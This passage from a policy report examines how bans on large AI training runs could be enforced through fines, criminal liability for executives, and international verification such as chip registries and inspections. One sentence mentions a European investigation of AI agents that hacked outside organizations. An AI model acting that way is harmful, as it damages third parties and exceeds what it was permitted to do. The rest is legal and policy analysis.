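The real chance is probably much lower, because enforcers have to find the violation, decide to sue and win. If those chances were 60, 50 and 70 percent, the combined chance would be 21 percent. Chip smuggling suggests an even lower figure, since the two large cases of March 2026 covered only about 8 percent of the estimated trade. At 8 percent, a fine has to be 12.5 times the gain to deter, or $2.5 billion in this example. Appeals weaken fines further by delaying payment. At a 10 percent yearly return, a $100 million fine paid five years later costs the company only $62 million in today's money.

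### What a developer gains by breaking today's laws

The $200 million gain assumes a ban on the run itself. The run is legal today, so a developer gains only what it saves by ignoring the rules that come with it. Filing a disclosure statement, for example, might take a few thousand dollars of staff time. Even a fine of $10,000 a day is a strong deterrent to skipping it, because a hundred-day violation risks $1 million.

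Skipping a safety test is more tempting because it can bring a release forward. OpenAI's 2025 revenue averaged about $36 million a day. If a two-week test cost the company a tenth of its revenue for that period, the loss would be about $50 million, fifty times California's maximum fine for one violation. Current American fines are therefore better at getting developers to file documents than at getting them to accept expensive delays.

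### Many violations and other losses

A low maximum fine per violation can still produce a large total if a court counts many violations. California's general consumer laws allow only $2,500 per violation, but in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because many thousands of brochures and other communications were counted separately. A court might treat a developer's false safety report as one violation of SB 53, or count each false statement in it, but twenty false statements would still bring at most $20 million.

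Lost business could cost a developer more than the fine. Governments and banks may avoid a supplier that has lied to regulators. For a developer worth $500 billion, a 1 percent fall in value is $5 billion.

Research on other industries suggests that how much a violation damages a company's reputation depends on who is harmed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found in 2005 that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in penalties, with little sign of additional damage to their reputation. Investors and customers punish a company that has cheated them, but pollution mostly harms other people.

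Reputation is likely to deter false safety reports, which are closer to accounting fraud, more than it deters oversized training runs, which are closer to pollution. The dangers of an oversized run would fall mainly on the public, and the developer's customers might even get a better product.

### The enforcement record so far

No court appears to have imposed a fine under SB 53. The closest test is California's case against OpenAI, which began in August 2026 with a formal investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

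California sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case was only about three weeks old in early December.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) shows that California is relying at least partly on older law. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety, and the claim doesn't depend on SB 53. It is unclear whether the suit also includes claims under SB 53.

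Older laws may deter more strongly than AI-specific fines. In 2019, three companies paid $305 million to settle a California public nuisance case over lead paint, which is 305 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would not block such suits, because it preserves generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers.

A first penalty under SB 53 would show how courts count violations. It could also matter outside California, since Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

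In Europe, the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations is an early test of the AI Act. Before the European Commission can fine a provider, it must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Who would have to pay

The American developer with 29,000 H100s could not easily avoid paying a fine, because courts can seize its assets, but it has enough money that fines alone would do little to enforce a ban. Congress could make fines a stronger deterrent by tying the maximum fine to the cost of the run or the company's revenue. A start-up that had spent all its money on chips would still be hard to deter, since it can't pay more than it has.

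Fines mostly cannot reach the foreign company that rents 3,000 chips. Its training run is too small to fall under the American state laws, and the EU can fine it only if the model comes under the AI Act. The renter can also abandon the shell company that signed the contract.

The developer's cloud provider has more to lose. US export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an unlicensed transaction. The 3,000 chips are worth $75 million at $25,000 each, so the maximum fine would be $150 million. Even if the whole $14.4 million rental were profit, a 10 percent chance of that fine would outweigh it. If BIS counted only the rental as the transaction's value, the maximum would fall to $28.8 million, and the chance of a fine would have to exceed 50 percent to outweigh the profit.

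A national government would refuse to pay a fine. The threat of a fine can still make its private suppliers more cautious, but a government that needs the chips badly enough can pay them extra for the risk.

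## Criminal penalties and the personal liability of executives

An executive has to serve a prison sentence personally, whereas a company can budget for a fine. No country appears to criminalize a training run for its size alone, so prosecutors would need a related offense, such as smuggling the chips or lying to officials. The frontier AI laws in force also don't appear to make executives criminally liable when their company fails to report a run as required.

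### Crimes that depend on a model's purpose

Governments that have tried to criminalize making an AI model have defined the offense by the model's purpose. In 2025, the British government proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create or adapt an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Later that year, a Tennessee state senator proposed making it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide. Both offenses could apply to a model trained on a single chip, but not to a 10^26 FLOP training run with an ordinary purpose.

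The US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that, under export law, Americans may need a license to help train a model for a company from an embargoed country if they know that the model is meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An engineer who deliberately ignored that rule could go to prison, whatever the size of the training run.

Congress has passed very little criminal law on AI. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by August. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent.

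### What prosecutors could charge today

Several general federal crimes could arise from an unauthorized run:

| Offense | Maximum prison term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Willful export-control violation | 20 years | A supplier ships chips to a buyer that it knows needs a license |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States | 10 years | A broker labels AI servers as something else |
| False statement to federal officials | 5 years | A buyer lies about who will use the chips |
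| Falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation | 20 years | A manager deletes training logs that investigators want |
| Criminal contempt | No fixed maximum | An executive continues a run after a judge has ordered it to stop |

"Willful" generally means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Prosecutors must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, so warning signs that would support a civil fine may not be enough for a conviction.

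The false-statement law covers matters within the federal government's authority. Because no federal law requires developers to report training runs, they have few occasions to lie to federal officials about them. A false safety report to California would normally fall under state law, and SB 53's penalties are civil. An American developer that trains on 29,000 legally purchased H100s therefore commits none of these crimes unless it lies to investigators, destroys evidence or defies a court.

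### Sentences in chip cases

Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. In June 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum under the main export-control statute would be 20 years. The extra day helps the prisoner because only federal sentences longer than a year qualify for time off for good conduct.

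Federal sentencing guidelines for evading national security export controls start at 63 to 78 months for someone with no criminal record, before reductions for pleading guilty, cooperating or playing a minor part. In a case outside AI, a judge gave a man less than that, 31 months, for conspiring to export military-grade radios to Russian government users, according to *Hungarian-Spanish Citizen Sentenced in Scheme to Export U.S. Military-Grade Radios*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia.

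Larger chip cases could produce longer sentences. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case also covered conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The export count alone carries up to 20 years in prison.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison for smuggling but agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*.

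One prison sentence is too little evidence to estimate an average. But for a smuggler who has an 8 percent chance of conviction and expects a year in prison if convicted, the expected punishment is about one month. That is a weak deterrent when a single order can be worth more than $100 million.

### Three routes to an executive

When prosecutors charge executives, it is usually for taking part in the crime, for example by ordering a shipment, approving a false document or agreeing to a plan. Prosecutors need evidence of what the executive knew and did, which can be hard to find in a large company, where the chief executive may have approved a budget and left the details to others.

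A certification rule requires executives to sign a statement and penalizes them if they sign a false one. The American model is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies must personally certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that they know of no material falsehood in it, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is willful.

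Certification makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance, because by signing, the executive confirms that someone checked. Prosecutors must still prove that the executive knew the statement was false. A developer's chief executive could similarly certify the compute used in every large run and the location of every cluster.

The strictest route is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which punishes executives for failing to prevent a violation they had the power to prevent. It began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and resold them under its own label, and it shipped some that were mislabeled or below strength. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about those shipments. It reasoned that the public can't protect itself from bad drugs, while the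 people who manage the business can at least look for problems.

The Court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse after the government had warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia. Park said he had assigned the problem to subordinates he trusted. The trial court fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

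If Congress applied the responsible corporate officer doctrine to an AI ban, a chief executive could be guilty when her engineers exceeded the legal compute limit. She could be guilty even without knowing the final compute figure, because she could have required a check before the run reached the limit. Courts have mostly used the doctrine for food, drugs and environmental hazards, and would be unlikely to extend it to AI training unless Congress wrote it into the law.

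### How Britain assigns responsibility

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must give regulators a written statement of that manager's duties. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike in *Park*, an executive who took sensible precautions has a good defense even if those precautions failed.

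In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB's supplier was ready for a computer migration. Abarca was the bank's chief information officer in 2018, when the migration failed and locked customers out of their accounts. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether the executive in charge of computing had tested the system for counting FLOP.

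These penalties are civil. A separate British law makes it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail through a reckless decision. Prosecutors don't appear to have used this law.

The Online Safety Act 2023 uses criminal liability more narrowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. That manager commits an offense by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company from giving false answers or destroying evidence, and can get up to two years in prison. Managers can also be liable if they help a company defy certain orders to protect children, or let it do so through neglect.

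Criminal penalties for executives who obstruct a regulator would suit AI enforcement because a conviction would not depend on a disputed compute estimate. A regulator could ask a developer for its training logs and name the executive who must supply them.

### What AI laws and proposals contain

Neither the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 appears to contain a responsible-officer rule or a certification requirement backed by criminal penalties. The New York and Illinois filings will list contacts, but being listed doesn't make someone liable for the training run.

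China comes closest to holding individuals liable for unauthorized training. Companies there must name a responsible employee in their algorithm filings, and the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) on managers directly responsible for the most serious violations. But neither rule would make anyone liable for an internal training run.

An early version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier model safety, would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor removed the perjury provision after industry objected. The final bill, which the governor vetoed, would still have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the certification, but with only civil penalties for a false statement.

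In Britain, Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed that businesses using or developing AI should name an AI officer. His proposal was in a private member's bill, which seldom becomes law without government support.

In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI proposed that Congress require licenses for training above a compute threshold and enforce the requirement with criminal as well as civil liability. Under such a law, starting a training run without a license could itself be a crime.

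The bills now before Congress do not go this far. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to willfully violate an emergency order suspending a model's development, or to willfully direct or induce someone else to do so. Each violation could bring up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill. An executive who told engineers to keep training would be covered, but one who carelessly failed to stop them probably would not. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions neither a responsible officer nor executive certification.

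A developer could apply for a hearing at the Commerce Department, which would have to decide within 30 days. But except on constitutional grounds, courts generally could not review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one. An executive could therefore face prison for defying a provisional order that no court had reviewed.

Other bills rely on financial penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow civil penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. Senator Marsha Blackburn proposes fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refuse federal evaluation, but no prison terms, in the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*.

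The most developed certification proposal comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which recommends that chief executives personally certify applications for high-risk chip export licenses. They would have to confirm that the application is accurate, that the company has done reasonable due diligence and that its controls are designed to prevent diversion. Executives who knowingly or recklessly certified something false could be prosecuted. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, because it would cover an executive who signed despite obvious reasons for doubt.

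### Would the threat of prison work?

The argument that personal liability deters where corporate fines fail has four premises:

1. Executives fear prison more than companies fear fines.
2. Investigators can tell which executive was responsible.
3. Prosecutors will bring charges.
4. Executives can't escape by moving abroad.

The best-supported argument for criminal penalties is that executives fear prison. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and a company can often cover an executive's legal costs, but executives must serve their own prison sentences. Scott Hammond, a senior US antitrust official, said in the 2000s that investigators had found price-fixing cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison. As a prosecutor, Hammond had an interest in making that case. However, Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First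 Century* (2013) that, for crime in general, the certainty of being caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. Even a 20-year maximum sentence would therefore do little to deter executives who expect an unauthorized training run to go undetected.

Responsibility is harder to establish when executives can blame their subordinates. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes–Oxley. Five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said they had hidden the accounting fraud from him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Responsibility for a frontier run is easier to trace, because someone has to approve spending $140 million and assign 29,000 chips to one project. A rule that named the responsible executive in advance would make it easier still.

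Prosecutors often settle with a large company and charge nobody who worked there. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett studied 306 settlements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors agreed not to pursue a company to conviction. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and most of those people were not top executives. In a recent export case, the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university, as the House committee reports. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged any of its executives.

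Owners of smaller companies run a greater risk of being charged, because an owner who handles orders personally is easier to connect to a crime than the head of a company with thousands of employees. Fortune (2025) reported charges against the chief executive and sole owner of a company that distributed Nvidia chips. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, are a rare exception at a large company, and he denies them.

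Even the responsible corporate officer doctrine has produced few prison terms. Three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty under it in 2007 and received probation. Two executives of Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, each got three months in jail. The offenses were misdemeanors with a maximum sentence of one year per count. Courts are reluctant to allow long sentences without proof of a guilty mind, so Congress would probably have to choose between a light penalty that is easy to impose and a heavy one that requires proof of intent.

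Moving abroad is more likely to help an executive escape punishment than finish a training run. Carlos Ghosn, the former head of Nissan, fled Japan in 2019 while awaiting trial and settled in Lebanon, which doesn't extradite its citizens. Extradition treaties also usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so if only the United States criminalized unlicensed training, an executive who fled to France might be safe from extradition. But the executive would leave behind the chips, most of the staff and possibly a personal fortune in company shares.

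The evidence suggests that personal liability can deter executives who expect enforcers to discover an unauthorized training run and trace it to them. It adds little if regulators cannot find the run or prosecutors prefer to settle with the company.

### Honest mistakes and uncertain estimates

Criminal liability could discourage honest reporting. Suppose a developer finds that a training run has accidentally gone 5 percent over a legal limit. If reporting it could send the chief executive to prison, the company's lawyers may advise everyone to say as little as possible. The threat of prosecution could also slow an investigation, because individuals, unlike companies under US law, can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them.

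American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly protect executives who promptly report an accidental overrun and pause the training. It should not protect an executive who reports only after the model is finished, since the company would already have the model.

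Compute estimates are uncertain because chip utilization varies, so a jury could not convict someone of exceeding 10^26 FLOP on the chip count alone. Lawmakers could allow for this uncertainty by setting the criminal threshold at 2×10^26 FLOP, twice the regulatory threshold, and imposing only civil penalties for runs between the two.

The developer's own plans are better evidence of intent. If an executive approved a run with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives

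6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

so the company knew before it started that the run would exceed 10^26. Prosecutors would still need to get the plan and show that the executive understood it.

Offenses that don't depend on the total number of operations used in training are easier to prove. Prosecutors can show, without knowing that number, that an executive lied about a cluster, deleted its logs or kept training after receiving an order to stop.

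### Whom prosecutors can reach

Executives of the American developer with 29,000 H100s face little criminal risk today because their training is legal. If Congress made unlicensed training a crime and required a named officer to certify every large run, a company with a known site and a large staff would find it very hard to evade the law. The officer would also have a personal reason to demand accurate records and refuse an illegal order.

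A foreign company that rents 3,000 chips can easily keep its executives out of reach of US prosecutors if they stay in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Its resellers in Singapore and Malaysia are more exposed, because both countries have such treaties and a broker who travels or banks abroad has more to lose than a shell company does. Criminal penalties could make it moderately difficult to find intermediaries willing to lie about the customer.

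A government can protect its officials from foreign prosecution as long as they stay home. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Similar charges could keep scientists at a state laboratory from traveling or working abroad, but wouldn't stop the laboratory's training run.

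## Checking compliance between states

Foreign prosecutors can't stop a government that trains a forbidden model in its own laboratory or shelters a company that does so. Most other domestic tools also fail, because the courts, the chip registry and potential whistleblowers are under that government's control. Other states have to detect the training run from outside or get the government to let in their inspectors.

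Governments rarely admit inspectors unless their rivals do the same, so most proposals begin with an international agreement. Verification is how the parties check each other's compliance. The main difficulty is that inspections can't prove a country has no secret cluster, however many of them find nothing, although finding a single undeclared cluster would prove a violation.

### Six layers of verification

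In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Inspectors must check that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that there is no large undeclared computing at known or hidden sites. They propose six layers of verification for uses of thousands of chips over several months:

| Layer | What it could detect | What it still needs |
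|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Secure designs that rival states trust, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, and software to analyze the data |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing missing from the operator's accounts | Tamper-proof equipment and trusted computers for repeating samples |
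| Whistleblower programs | Any violation an insider knows about | Protection from the insider's own government |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Access to the staff |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | No new technology |

States could start on the last three layers with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

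One argument for using several layers of verification is that each, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so the others would still work if one failed. If each layer has a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run and the chances are independent, three layers together have a 66 percent chance and six have an 88 percent chance. The chances may not be independent, though, because a government that confines its project to a few hundred loyal people on a military base weakens whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence all at once.

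### Three claims a state might have to prove

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines three claims a state might have to prove to its rivals: that its chips are where it says they are, that known chips are not part of a large training run, and that a model's test results are authentic.

Inspectors could start locating chips now by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, and a state can spread a training run over many buildings.

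An operator could use compute accounting to show that its known chips are not training a large model. Inspectors first check samples of its records, as in Shavit's proposal for re-running parts of a training run. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This is very demanding when the limit is low. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a cluster that can do 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days could reach it in one day, so its operator has to account for more than 99 percent of the chip-hours in that period. Estimates from power use or chip counts are too rough for that, so the result would depend on the sampled records.

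Authentic test results require that the test is run on the right model, that neither side can steal or rig it, and that it measures what matters. Some chips can already run code in a sealed area that neither side can look into, which helps with the first two requirements. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a capable state, and they think the science of testing models is too immature to meet the third.

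Secrecy is an obstacle to all of this, because a state won't show its models and data to a rival. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a neutral data center that both sides build and guard together. It would work in four steps:

1. As the inspected state's chips work, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
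2. The state later sends the actual data, encrypted, to the neutral data center.
3. Computers there check that the data match the commitment, so the state can't substitute a harmless record.
4. They run the other side's tests on the data and release only the results.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are pessimistic and include rapid progress in algorithms and easy training across many sites. They prefer devices outside the chip, because nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices might take only months to design and install, though the cost of using them widely is unknown.

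### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the treaty behind the 10^24 FLOP ban discussed in earlier sections. Its aim is to prevent AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until developers can build it safely. The limits depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
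|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before it starts |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and register its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

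The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Under favorable conditions, that many chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspected secret sites. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could visit up to 20 sites a year in any one country. That is too few to search at random. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the location of a secret cluster to 200 buildings, 20 random visits would have a 10 percent chance of including the right one.

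The treaty would also cover governments that shelter violators, by making each country responsible for every training run in its territory. Other countries could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

### Why better algorithms weaken hardware checks

The compute needed for a given capability may be falling much faster than the two-thirds a year that Seferis and Fist cite. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives a range from threefold a year, which is the same rate, to 60-fold. Even the low end is a problem for a treaty meant to last decades. The table takes a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today and gives the number of H100s that could train an equally capable one in a hundred-day run.

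| Years from now | H100s needed if compute falls 3 times a year | H100s needed if it falls 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,700 | 480 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 8 |
| 4 | 360 | Less than 1 |

In about four years at the slow rate, or 13 months at the fast rate, developers could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with too little compute to trigger the treaty's ban. Every hardware check gets weaker as this happens, because satellites, chip registers and power meters have to detect smaller clusters. Governments can lower the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

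These rates may overstate what a small cluster can do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that some of the most important inventions help less in small training runs than in large ones. A violator with a few hundred chips would still gain something each year.

The draft treaty restricts research as well as training, and Scher (2026) examines how compliance with the research restrictions could be checked. Tracking chips would help little, because about half of the inventions used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the treaty's registration limit, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

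People are easier to monitor, because perhaps only tens of thousands worldwide can advance frontier AI. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most useful against secret projects. For known AI companies, he favors software that reads their code and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors could also review the code of every run on a monitored cluster, which would make it hard for a state that had secretly invented a better method to use it on its largest clusters.

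Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This guess applies only to people who fear the law, which excludes scientists working under government orders. AI systems that do research themselves would make secret government projects harder to detect, since a secret data center would then need few human researchers who might talk. Scher also warns that governments could misuse enforcement powers for surveillance and political repression.

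### What arms inspectors have found

New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check whether it carried the number of warheads its owner had declared. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, nearly all that the treaty allowed in that time. Russia blocked inspections from resuming in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

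Eighteen visits were enough because each side had declared its weapons, and missile bases are hard to hide. The method would work well for counting chips at large registered data centers, but less well for checking how operators use them, because a chip, unlike a missile with too many warheads, is a violation only when it is used for forbidden work.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, learned in Iraq that inspecting declared sites can miss a secret program. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center about twice a year and found the declared uranium in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly running an enrichment program, partly in other buildings at the same center. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them far wider access.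 In June 1991, they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

Inspectors also had trouble convincing governments that Iraq had stopped. By March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and later searches confirmed the inspectors' finding. A state that really gave up frontier training could face the same disbelief, especially if it kept rivals out of its military data centers.

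In Iran, the leads came from outside the agency. An exile group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France revealed another at Fordow in 2009. For months, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran and renovated the building, but in 2003 they still found particles of enriched uranium there, whereas a cluster leaves no such residue once its operator has wiped the drives. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let disputes over access last up to 24 days. That would be far too long for AI inspectors, which supports the 24-hour rule in the draft treaty.

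The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever requested one. One likely reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Routine inspections have worked much better. Members declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

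Challenge inspections could be even rarer under the draft AI treaty than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The draft would require both the United States and China to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. New START is a better model because it let each side use its yearly inspections without accusing the other of a violation.

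A state can also continue a violation after it is caught. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A state training a prohibited AI model might need only months to finish, which would leave far less time for sanctions to work.

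### What governments have agreed

As of December 2026, no international agreement appears to limit the size of a training run or let one government inspect another's data centers. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their 2026 summit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that their discussions of AI centered on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own framework for voluntary reporting by AI developers.

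Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call on November 9. The United States and China did not sign. The English text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the signers agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak. Outside testing could verify some facts about a company's model, but the call does not appear to give governments any way to check one another.

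On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the UK would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed subjects include human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Governments have not agreed on a text, so the compact has no means of verification yet. Independent checks could provide one if they covered state laboratories as well as companies.

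### What a government could still hide

No treaty currently bars a government from training a frontier model. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a secret 10^26 FLOP training run would be very difficult, because the government would have to keep 29,000 chips off the register, hide a 40-megawatt site and trust a large staff to keep the secret. This assumes that inspectors had found nearly all the country's chips at the start, but Barnett warns that states expecting a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand.

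A government could still easily hide a training run just above the 10^24 FLOP limit, since it would need to hold back only about 290 H100s and put them in an ordinary building.

Private evaders would have fewer places to train models. The American developer with 29,000 H100s would have foreign inspectors in its data center. The foreign company that wants 3,000 chips would need a host government willing to lie for it and risk sanctions, or one outside the treaty that already had chips, because treaty members would stop selling chips to non-members.
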